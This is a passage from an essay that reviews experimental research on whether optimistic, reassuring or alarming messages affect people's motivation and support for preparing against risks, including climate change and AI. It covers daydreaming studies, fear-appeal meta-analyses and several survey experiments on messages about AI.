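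Expecting success went with succeeding, but the graduates and patients were predicting events that depended heavily on themselves, so their expectations included some confidence in their own abilities. That is closer to the belief that efficacy messages are meant to create. None of the four studies measured a belief that success would come regardless of effort, so the results are not a defence of reassurance. There was even a hint of complacency, since graduates who expected a job sent out no more applications than the others, and students who expected romance were not noticeably readier to confess their feelings. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that confident people may have thought such efforts unnecessary.

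The fantasies are closer to benefit visions, since neither involves a probability. Oettingen and Mayer acknowledge that pleasant fantasies can help people explore what they might want, which fits the argument that a vision gives people an aim. They also suggest that people may be most motivated when they expect success while picturing the difficulties.

### What a daydream does to energy

In four experiments, Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, randomly assigned American undergraduates to different daydreams to test whether positive fantasies reduce energy. In the first, 164 women imagined wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined being admired, and the other half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Kappes and Oettingen measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after a heartbeat, which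 tends to rise as the body gets ready for effort. It fell by an average of 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the admired group and rose by 0.2 in the other. The assignment explained about 2.4 per cent of the variation in blood pressure change.

Another 50 students imagined either winning a $200 essay prize or trying for it and having things go badly. Those who imagined winning then rated their energy at 2.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.75 for the others. The difference could mean that happy thoughts drained people or that unhappy ones roused them, so the next experiment used a neutral comparison. Some students imagined a week in which everything went really well, and the rest wrote down their thoughts about the coming week. The first group again reported less energy, 2.27 compared with 3.00, and a week later said they had accomplished less.

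That last result is the paper's only one about what happened after participants left the laboratory, and it is fragile. It comes from 40 students and is barely statistically significant. Six of the 23 students in the happy group did not return, compared with three of the 26 in the neutral group. The accomplishment score also included questions about how disappointing the week had been and how it compared with what the student had imagined. Someone told to imagine a perfect week is likely to find the real one disappointing, even if she worked as hard as ever.

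In the final experiment, eighty students who had drunk nothing for four hours ate dry, salty crackers. Half could then drink as much water as they liked. Each student next imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a glass of iced water. Among those who were no longer thirsty, blood pressure fell by 7.1 points after the exam daydream and by 1.6 after the water daydream. The pattern was reversed among the thirsty students, though less clearly. People seem to relax most when they daydream about getting what they currently want most.

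This matters for visions of AI, which usually describe benefits to humanity at large. A seriously ill reader who pictures a cure might respond as the students did when they imagined an A. A healthy reader who pictures a clinic in a distant village may relax less, because the picture doesn't satisfy a pressing need of her own. This is only a guess, since nobody in these experiments imagined a public good.

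Later work from the same laboratory had similar results. PsyPost's *Positive fantasies about the future predict symptoms of depression* describes a study of 148 students in which more positive fantasies predicted lower course grades, and lower grades predicted symptoms of depression two months later. This study was also correlational. Oettingen took part in all of this research, and the evidence would be stronger if independent laboratories had repeated the experiments on larger and more varied groups.

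### Pairing the wish with the obstacle

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines a wish fulfilled and then the main obstacle to it. The review *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* describes the fantasy as a background against which the obstacle stands out. Researchers often add an if-then plan, such as "If it rains on Tuesday, I will exercise indoors."

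Cross and Sheffield (2019), in *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change*, pooled studies with 1,528 participants. They found that mental contrasting improved health outcomes at up to four weeks, with an effect of *g* = 0.28. This means the average person who used the technique did 0.28 standard deviations better than the average person who did not, and better than about 61 per cent of that group.

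Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, examined mental contrasting combined with if-then plans for goals of every kind. Across 24 studies and 15,907 people, they found an effect size of 0.336. Small studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing from the literature, and adjusting for this reduced the effect size to 0.242.

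Even the adjusted figure may overstate the method's effect. Two trials among students taking online courses supplied 13,909 of the participants, or 87 per cent. Their effects were 0.09 and 0.06, and neither was clearly different from zero. The other 22 studies averaged about 90 people each and mostly reported much bigger effects. The pooled figure gives those small studies far more weight than their share of participants would, because it is calculated on the assumption that the true effect varies between settings. That assumption is reasonable, but the two large trials are better evidence of what happens when thousands of strangers read the same instructions. Wang and colleagues also found a weaker effect when people worked from a document (0.277) than when they dealt with an experimenter (0.465), and a public message is much more like a document.

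How much the contrasting contributes is also unclear. Across 42 studies of children, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 for if-then plans alone, about the same as for the combination. The populations and goals differ, so this doesn't show that the contrasting adds nothing, but it suggests that telling people exactly what to do, and when, may account for much of the benefit.

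A recent trial in 28 British workplaces was less encouraging. *A Mixed-Methods Cluster Randomised Waitlist-Controlled Trial of a Goal-Based Behaviour Change Intervention* reports that 225 staff chose a wish about their health and wellbeing, and some of them then received guidance on obstacles and plans. After four weeks, the guided group had made no more progress than the rest (a difference of −0.19 on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from −1.08 to +0.71), and their anxiety had risen. Focus groups suggested one likely reason was that the exercise targeted motivation, while many of the barriers were outside the staff's control. Trying to prepare a country for AI by motivating its citizens would run into the same problem on a larger scale.

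Mental contrasting also works differently for people who doubt that they can succeed. According to the theory that Wang and colleagues summarise, people with high expectations commit more firmly to a goal after facing the obstacle, while people with low expectations postpone the goal or drop it. Dropping a hopeless private goal is sensible because it frees a person to pursue a better one, but giving up on a shared danger could be harmful. A speaker who describes a good future and is frank about the obstacles may encourage hopeful listeners but persuade the rest that the cause is lost.

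Most of this research concerns things people want. *Mental contrasting of a negative future facilitates COVID 19 preventative behaviors* (2024) is closer to preparedness, because it reports two randomised trials that applied mental contrasting to a future people feared. The trials aimed to encourage behaviour that included keeping physical distance and paying attention to information about the disease. As the title indicates, the technique helped. A person can take such precautions alone and at once, which is also true of most of the goals in the wider literature.

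### From daydreaming students to national economies

In *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014) asked whether positive thinking about the future could harm whole societies. They used a computer to count positive language about the future in the economy page of USA Today during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The more positive the language was in a given week, the further the Dow Jones share index fell over the next week and the next month.

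Sevincer and colleagues also examined the inaugural addresses of American presidents since the New Deal of the 1930s. Discover's *An optimistic president portends economic disaster* quotes the finding that more positive addresses preceded larger declines in gross domestic product and employment during the president's term. The Association for Psychological Science's *Idealistic Thinking Linked With Economic Slump* reports their conclusion that a climate of positive thinking may contribute to a downturn. If so, optimistic economic forecasts would make themselves less likely to come true.

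The evidence for this is weak, chiefly because there are so few cases. Franklin Roosevelt and his successors had given only about twenty inaugural addresses by the time of the study. If the correlation across twenty addresses were 0.5, which would be large for this sort of research, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, or from almost nothing to a very strong relationship. One unusual presidency could shift the result a good deal. Researchers can also choose among several ways to score optimism and several measures of the economy, and with twenty cases some combination may well produce a pattern by chance.

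Even a solid correlation would have other explanations. A president who takes office at the top of a boom has good reason to sound cheerful, and growth tends to slow after a peak regardless of what anyone says. The newspaper study has many more data points, but they all come from one crisis, in which journalists may have written most about recovery when the news was worst. Also, if optimistic coverage reliably came before a fall in share prices, traders could profit by selling after each optimistic week, and their selling would soon eliminate the pattern.

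Experiments on public messages give firmer evidence. Climate researchers have run more of these experiments than researchers in most fields, and their debate over hopeful and gloomy messages is much like the one over AI.

### Good news and bad news about the climate

Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) tested whether hopeful news about climate change convinces people that effort makes a difference or makes them complacent. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, some participants read an optimistic message about recent progress in curbing the world's carbon emissions, and others read a pessimistic one. Hornsey and Fielding found signs of complacency. The optimistic message left people feeling less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one, and it motivated them less to reduce emissions. It did not strengthen their belief that effort makes a difference.

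This is probably the closest that research outside AI has come to the critic's claim. Readers of the optimistic message were told only that things were improving, which is milder than a reassurance, yet even this seems to have lowered their sense of danger without making action look more worthwhile. However, the study compared good news with bad news, so some of the gap may be due to the bad news raising motivation. It also measured only what people said they were willing to do.

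In *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals*, Brandi Morris and colleagues (2020) compared appeals whose endings differed in emotional tone. Pessimistic endings led people to see a greater risk and strengthened their belief that their own actions could make a difference. The second result is the opposite of what we would expect if gloom paralysed people, as defenders of hope often argue. The statistical analysis traced these effects to emotional arousal. Pessimistic endings stirred people more, and those who were more stirred judged both the danger and the usefulness of action to be greater.

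A much larger trial, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), complicates the conclusion that a speaker who wants action should be gloomy. It assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries either to a comparison group or to one of eleven interventions that experts had proposed. It then measured their belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a dull task. The task was to search lists of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and participants who kept at it got real trees planted.

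The gloomy intervention, which gave people alarming facts about climate change to provoke negative emotion, increased willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent. No other intervention increased it more, and effects on the other measures were much smaller. The largest increase in belief was 2.3 per cent, from an intervention that made climate change feel closer to home. The largest increase in policy support was 2.6 per cent, from having people write a letter to a member of a future generation. No intervention increased the effort people put into planting trees, and several, including the gloomy one, reduced it.

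Because the gloomy message increased sharing but reduced tree planting, a study that measured only one of these would have given a misleading picture of its effect. Fatigue may explain some of the drop in tree planting, since people who have just read an upsetting text may have less patience for the lists of numbers in that task. A more hopeful intervention, one of the eleven tested, did not increase tree planting either. It was close to an efficacy message, describing cases in which collective action had solved earlier problems, such as the damage to the ozone layer.

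### Fear, with and without a remedy

Health campaigners have a much longer record of alarming people on purpose. They use fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change behaviour, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In *Appealing to fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 papers with 27,372 participants, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people who received a fear appeal scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions and behaviour than people in comparison groups. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

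An efficacy statement tells the audience that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 with an efficacy statement and 0.21 without one. This fits the previous section's rule that a precaution is worth more when the listener thinks it would avert more of the harm. The smaller effect also shows that warnings can help without instructions, contrary to common belief, at least for the kinds of danger in these studies.

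The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 also calls for caution because it comes from comparing different studies, and the messages that explained a remedy may have differed in other ways. For example, campaigners may describe a remedy more often when a simple and effective one exists. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found stronger effects when the recommended action was done once, such as having a test, than when it had to be kept up, such as a diet. Most preparation for AI has to be kept up; a testing body, for example, needs money every year.

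The meta-analysis combines attitudes and intentions with behaviour, so we can't tell from its average how many people went for the test. The tree-planting result shows why this distinction matters. But nothing in the meta-analysis supports the idea that warnings generally make people give up. Those who think warnings about AI cause despair need to explain why AI should be different. They may be able to, because people who fear superintelligent AI can't do anything about it as direct as quitting smoking to avoid lung cancer.

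### Does a promised fix weaken other efforts?

Optimistic messages about technology often claim that engineers will solve the problem. Climate researchers worry that such promises weaken support for cutting emissions. They call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where people who are covered may take less care. The results of two experiments on this question appear to conflict.

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults, some of whom read about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Reading about removal in general, about machines that capture the gas directly, or about burning plants for energy and burying the resulting gas made climate change seem less threatening. People who felt less threatened were less supportive of policies to cut emissions.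 This pattern was stronger among conservatives than among liberals. Reading about replanting forests, which also removes carbon, did not have this effect, and it increased support for emissions policies among conservatives.

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found that hearing about a possible fix for climate change did not make people do less about it themselves. They told some of their more than 650 German participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let all of them give up money to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about the spraying paid for more offsetting than those who had not. The data suggested that the informed group saw the spraying itself as a threat, so news of a possible fix made the situation look worse to them.

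Merk and colleagues have the better measure, since their participants gave up real money and the comparison follows directly from random assignment. The American result is less direct because, although random assignment shows that reading about removal changed how threatened people felt, the link between feeling less threatened and supporting fewer policies is a correlation. In some groups the text also raised support in other ways, which partly made up for the loss. The American survey does have the advantage of asking about public policy, since someone can buy a carbon offset and still vote against a carbon tax.

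The two findings are compatible if a fix's effect depends on how it changes the listener's idea of the danger. A machine that cleans the air makes the problem sound manageable, while a plan to dim the sun makes it sound desperate. This would also explain why different technical fixes have different effects, as different kinds of optimism do.

AI companies promise technical fixes too, and they often propose using AI systems to help make later ones safe. Some listeners may conclude that competent people are handling the problem. Others may be alarmed that the plan for controlling powerful machines depends on other powerful machines. The climate experiments show that both responses can occur, so it would be a mistake to assume either one.

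### What carries over to AI

Many of these experiments used one short text or exercise and measured the response soon afterwards, whereas people hear about AI from rival speakers over many years. A brief experiment can't show whether a small effect might fade by the next morning or build up if the same cheerful message came from every source. Also, when the head of an AI company offers reassurance, it comes from someone selling the product, which isn't true of most texts in these experiments.

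The threats were also familiar. Most adults already have a settled view of smoking or climate change, which may be why the interventions in the 63-country trial changed beliefs so little. Views about AI are probably less fixed, so a message might change them more. But listeners may also lack a clear idea of the danger, and an efficacy message is hard to follow if they don't understand what the action is supposed to prevent. Experiments that use actual messages about AI can settle some of these questions.

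The biggest difference from AI is that the people in these experiments could act for themselves. A graduate can send another application and a patient can practise walking on stairs, but hardly anyone can test an AI model or write a licensing law. The research therefore applies best to precautions people can take themselves. A warning about phone calls that use a cloned voice, with advice to agree on a family password, is an ordinary fear appeal with an efficacy statement, and there is good reason to expect it to work.

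The closest these studies come to measuring effects on laws and public bodies is stated policy support, which changed by only a few per cent in the largest trial. Among citizens, the effect of optimism may depend on how much effort an action takes. Kappes and Oettingen mention earlier research in which imagining an outcome made people more likely to do very easy things, such as returning a prepaid postcard. They suggest that pleasant fantasies do harm when the task is hard. An optimistic vision of AI might therefore help to collect signatures for a petition but weaken the long campaign needed to turn it into law.

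These samples don't include the ministers, officials and company directors who decide most about AI. A minister who hears that AI will go well is in some respects more like the graduate than the ordinary newspaper reader, because her own effort affects the result. But she also has advisers, opponents and a budget to defend, and any of these could matter more than how energetic she feels after reading a hopeful essay.

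## Survey experiments on messages about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether good news about AI makes people want less regulation of it. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, or by 40 per cent when combined with energy efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Another two read that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year, and that AI could eventually use as much each year as the Netherlands or Sweden. In each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

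Respondents answered most questions on scales from −100 to +100. The table gives the average answer of the group that read nothing, then the change produced by each kind of news.

| Statement | No message | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the environment positively | +8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | +41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
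| Government should support AI-enabled heating and cooling | +6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of good news, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate of −4.2 runs from about −9.8 to +1.4, so good news may have had no effect. Because Brodeur and colleagues had registered their prediction in advance, they could use a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. The result still missed the usual threshold (p = 0.069, against 0.05). The rise after bad news passed the same test, but only when they adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and habits.

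There is a clear gap of almost ten points between people who read good news and people who read bad news. As in Hornsey and Fielding's climate experiment, this gap doesn't show how much effect the hopeful message had by itself.

Even if we accept the −4.2, it is only a fifth of the change in belief, and it leaves the average respondent firmly in favour of stricter rules. The good news raised support for subsidies much more, but this was to be expected, because the text had just described how AI saves energy in buildings and the subsidy was for AI that controls their heating and cooling. All these answers are stated opinions or intentions, and nobody had to write to a representative, give up money or buy one of the AI-controlled thermostats that the survey asked about.

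The finding extends only partly to other dangers from AI. Good news about energy did not make people more hopeful about what AI would do to humanity (+1.8, well within chance), whereas bad news about energy made them less hopeful (−10.5). This might mean that bad news about one subject affects people's views of another more than good news does. Brodeur and colleagues offer the more mundane explanation that the good news was about buildings and the bad news was about AI in general.

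The good news in the experiment also described AI's benefits without denying the harm, and it said the largest benefits depended on policy. AI can save energy in offices even though data centres use a great deal of it, so a reader could believe the whole message and still want stricter rules. A message that AI will not escape human control is different because it denies the danger itself, and anyone who believes it has much less reason to want rules against that danger.

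### A politician promises a better future

A larger experiment is more relevant to the critic's complaint. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some respondents read a short speech about automation and AI by an invented politician, and the rest read no speech.

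In the optimistic speech, the politician says AI will bring a better future, with higher productivity, new jobs, more creative work and opportunities for everyone. He promises to promote AI and to make sure that "misplaced fears" do not stop it. In the pessimistic speech, he predicts fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promises to protect workers. In a balanced speech, he says the future is uncertain, describes both possibilities and promises both kinds of policy.

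Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches, so the pessimistic one is the clearest request for protection. Among people who had read no speech, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of the petitions. The next table shows the effect of each speech in percentage points.

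| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Willing to sign the pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −1.4 (within chance) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (within chance) | +0.9 (within chance) |

The first row supports the critic. After reading one cheerful speech, slightly fewer people wanted the government to act, and slightly fewer were willing to ask for protection. The fall in demand for intervention came entirely from people who were already pessimistic about AI and jobs. A reassuring speaker would most like to calm these people, who are also the most likely to press for safeguards.

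The effect was small, however. If 64 per cent of the public wants intervention and a speech lowers this by 2.6 points, a clear majority still wants it. Battiston and colleagues describe their results as similar in all three countries, but their estimates for each country vary a good deal. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points in the United States and by 2.4 in Germany, where the change could have been due to chance, and it made no difference in Italy. Willingness to sign the pessimistic petition fell by 5.2 points among Americans, with no clear change among Germans or Italians. The American respondents took the survey in the weeks before a presidential election, which may have affected their reaction to a politician's speech. It would be rash to assume that the American result holds elsewhere unless the experiment is repeated at a quieter time.

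When asked about particular policies, people who had read the optimistic speech were somewhat more likely than people who had read nothing to favour redistribution. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to favour constraints on large technology companies. All three speeches had roughly this effect, so reading about the subject at all may have led people to select more policies. Respondents may also dislike the idea of politicians "intervening" but still approve of specific measures when they see them in a list.

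The results for the balanced speech may be the most useful for people who speak in public about AI. That speech described many of the same benefits as the optimistic speech, but it raised demand for intervention. Its effect on petitions came almost entirely from people abandoning the optimistic petition. Describing AI's benefits did not make people less wary when the speaker described the dangers too, which supports von Wendt's request that optimists add caveats.

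### From willingness to signatures

Battiston and colleagues went further than most survey researchers in trying to measure behaviour, by using real petitions. On the last screen, respondents could follow a link to Change.org and sign the petition they had chosen. About 43 per cent of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only 320 people did, which is just under 3 per cent of the sample and about one in fifteen of those who had said they would.

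More than half the signatures went to the balanced petition, 36 per cent to the pessimistic one and 12 per cent to the optimistic one. Change.org's records could not be matched to the speeches, so nobody knows whether the optimistic speech reduced actual signatures. If the people it put off would have followed through at the same rate as everyone else, a 3-point fall in willingness would reduce signatures by about 0.2 points, or two people in every thousand. The true figure might well be smaller, because people who changed their minds after reading three paragraphs were probably less keen to sign in the first place.

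The effects on policy opinions also faded. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later and found no remaining difference between those who had read different speeches. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. Such events also distract people from a single speech in ordinary life, though the effects of repeated messages might last longer.

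Another weakness is that about a third of those who began the survey did not finish. Some gave up at questions that checked whether they had understood the speech, and the dropouts were more often young, poor or less educated. Battiston and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for this and got slightly stronger results.

### Telling people that the change is close

If people fail to prepare because they think AI's effects are far away, telling them that the effects are near should prompt them to prepare. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The texts differed only in the forecast date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast.

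Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, money for retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group that had not, but no difference in the policies people wanted.

When each date was considered separately, only the most distant, 2060, clearly increased worry. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that 2060 may have seemed more believable. A forecast that nurses and programmers would lose their jobs within two years may have sounded like hype, and people who don't believe a warning have no reason to act on it. The forecasts also didn't say which policy would help, much like the weaker fear appeals in health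 research, which offer no remedy.

Battiston and colleagues did attach a promise to their warning, and their pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention. But it raised support for particular protective policies no more than the other speeches did, except for a tax on robots, which its readers favoured clearly more than readers of the optimistic speech did. They also describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers may feel that the danger is closer when they watch a machine do their own work than when they are given a date for it.

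Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 working-age British respondents use a generative AI system instead of reading about one. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, whereas the critic would expect them to want less protection. This doesn't refute the critic, because the experiment tested experience with AI rather than messages about it, and the policies were about welfare in general. But it shows that a more positive view of AI need not bring complacency about its effects on society.

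### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction weaken preparedness by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about people. If so, these warnings would have the same effect as reassuring people about those existing harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more.

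Worrying more about one danger from AI evidently doesn't make people worry less about others, but a government department has a fixed budget and a limited number of expert staff. In a review of the research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. An official who moves two of her five analysts from discrimination cases to catastrophic risk weakens preparation for the first to strengthen preparation for the second, even if she remains just as worried about discrimination.

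Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems, a modest claim that fits the evidence. The experiments make it hard to argue that warnings of extinction make the public complacent about other problems, but they do not show that the warnings lead anyone to act.

### Choosing the most motivating message

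*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends that public campaigns about AI focus on jobs and children instead of extinction, in the hope that laws passed because of these concerns, such as compulsory safety testing, will also guard against catastrophe. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published the paper in November 2025.

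Trippenbach and colleagues spend much of the paper reviewing psychological research from other fields. They report that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Each of these tendencies might make warnings of extinction fail, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. The research on fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled also gives reason to doubt that mentioning death generally makes people stop listening.

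The new evidence consists of a five-country survey of people's concerns, which did not test any messages, and a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. For the test, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical respondent therefore saw each message about three times.

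Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth of the six themes. The method is good at separating messages that might all be rated "fairly persuasive" on an ordinary scale, because it forces people to choose.

The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues can't show that any message works, because one message has to come first and another last whether all eighteen would lead people to contact their representatives or none would. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and it did not check whether anyone went on to act. Respondents were predicting what would move them, and the Change.org figures suggest that such predictions can be far from what people do.

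Although jobs were the winning theme and may still be the best subject available to campaigners, the randomised experiments don't show that warnings about jobs mobilise people. In the paper's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses did not change the policies people wanted. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech, which was almost entirely about jobs, did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

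### What people say about their own change of mind

A small pilot study, Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, seems to point the other way. Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts on catastrophic risks from AI. One text reported experts' concerns, another explained how an AI system might pursue its goals too literally, a third compared humanity facing superintelligence to an eight-year-old trying to manage adults, and the last told a story about people gradually losing control. Participants spent an average of about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned, and 81 per cent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

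Wilson's study design can't support his claim of a definitive finding that short texts can influence concern about AI. He didn't measure concern before the reading, and he had no comparison group that went without a text. He asked participants whether "this reading" had affected their concern, so they could guess what he was looking for. The answer options also favored increased concern, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to please him.

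Also, people often don't remember what they thought five minutes ago, so they infer it. A woman who was already worried about AI might read an alarming text, notice that she is worried, conclude that the text caused it, and report a change that didn't happen.

A better design is to ask everyone the same question, such as "How concerned are you about AI?", and compare people who have read the text with people who haven't, so no one has to judge how their own views have changed. Brodeur and colleagues did this and found that reading bad news raised support for regulation by about 5 points on a 200-point scale. If they had instead asked readers whether the text had made them more supportive, a large majority might well have said yes.

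Wilson's pilot still shows that people could read the texts quickly and that very few felt put off, since only two said they had become less concerned. He also assigned the four texts at random, so he could compare them fairly with one another. The story about losing control scored highest, but with 25 readers for each text, the differences could have been due to chance. The pilot gives a reason to test that story on a larger sample.

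### Why the results seem to conflict

The table below lists the experiments. Except in the last two rows, the effects compare people who received the message with people who did not.

| Study | Message | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI saves energy | 2,142, US | Support for stricter environmental rules | −4.2 on a 200-point scale, uncertain |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI uses a lot of energy | Same | Same | +5.4 |
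| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic speech | 11,418, US, Germany, Italy | Want intervention; would sign a petition | −2.6 points; −3.0 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic speech | Same | Same | +6.7 points; no clear change |
| Menon and Zhang | AI will replace workers by a given date | 2,440, US | Concern about unemployment; policy preferences | Higher; no change found |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe | 10,800 across three experiments, US and UK | Concern about catastrophe; about present harms | Higher; no fall |
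| Haslberger and colleagues | None (people used AI) | 1,041, UK | View of AI; support for progressive social policy | More positive; higher |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Eighteen warnings | 1,063, US | Ranking as a reason to act | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Wilson | Four texts on catastrophe | 100, US | Self-reported change | 79% more concerned, 81% more supportive of regulation |

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Messages have their largest effects on answers to questions that nearly repeat them. For example, people who have just read that AI saves energy say that AI is good for the environment. Effects are smaller on questions about what governments should do, and smaller still or absent on questions about what the respondent will do. Menon and Zhang found no change in policy preferences, but like Hoes and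 Gilardi, they found an increase in concern.

Sample size explains more of the discrepancy between the studies' findings. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and they will often miss anything smaller. In the same units, Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech changed demand for intervention by about 0.14 and their optimistic speech by about 0.05. Brodeur and colleagues' good news changed support for regulation by about 0.08. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed effects of these sizes, though their result does rule out a big shift in policy preferences.

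The messages also differed in strength. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, which ensured that they gave it far more attention than most people give a politician's speech. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read only headlines, and many must have seen similar ones before.

Limited knowledge of AI may make people's opinions easier to change, but people can also hold firm expectations about a technology they don't understand. Fewer than a quarter of Battiston and colleagues' respondents knew that language models work by predicting patterns, yet two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The optimistic speech changed the policy views of people who were already pessimistic, while the drop in willingness to sign came from people who had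 started with no clear opinion. Energy use may have been a newer subject to many respondents than job losses. Readers of every text in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, positive or negative, felt less well informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, perhaps because the texts raised a question they hadn't considered.

### Whether anyone has tested reassurance

None of these experiments tests reassurance by itself. The good news in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment described a benefit and tied most of it to policy. Hoes and Gilardi included headlines about benefits, but they were studying whether one danger distracts from another. The texts Wilson used and the messages Trippenbach and colleagues used were about risks.

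Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech comes closest, since the politician says flatly that the future will be better. But he also promises a policy and tells listeners that fear of technology is misplaced, which makes him sound more like Andreessen than Altman. Respondents who turned against intervention may have felt safer, which would be a fall in *p* in the rule for deciding when to prepare. Or they may have accepted that interfering with AI would be costly, which would be a rise in *c*. The critic's complaint is only about *p*.

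The harm discussed in the speech was also unemployment. People know what unemployment is and can imagine what a government might do about it. Few have a clear idea of what losing control of an AI system would mean, so they may rely more on a confident speaker, or they may ignore the subject whatever he says.

A direct test would give one group a plain prediction that AI will go well, a second group the same prediction plus a step that named people must take, and a third an unrelated text of similar length. Researchers would ask all three groups how likely they think harm is and how much a precaution would help, then let them write to a representative or donate part of their payment. Comparing the first two groups would show whether an efficacy message can undo the effect of reassurance, as it does in the invented example of the government that prepares after all.

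Such a test should also vary the speaker. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the news but, unlike the head of an AI company, neither was selling AI.

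## What happened when the public was reassured before a disaster

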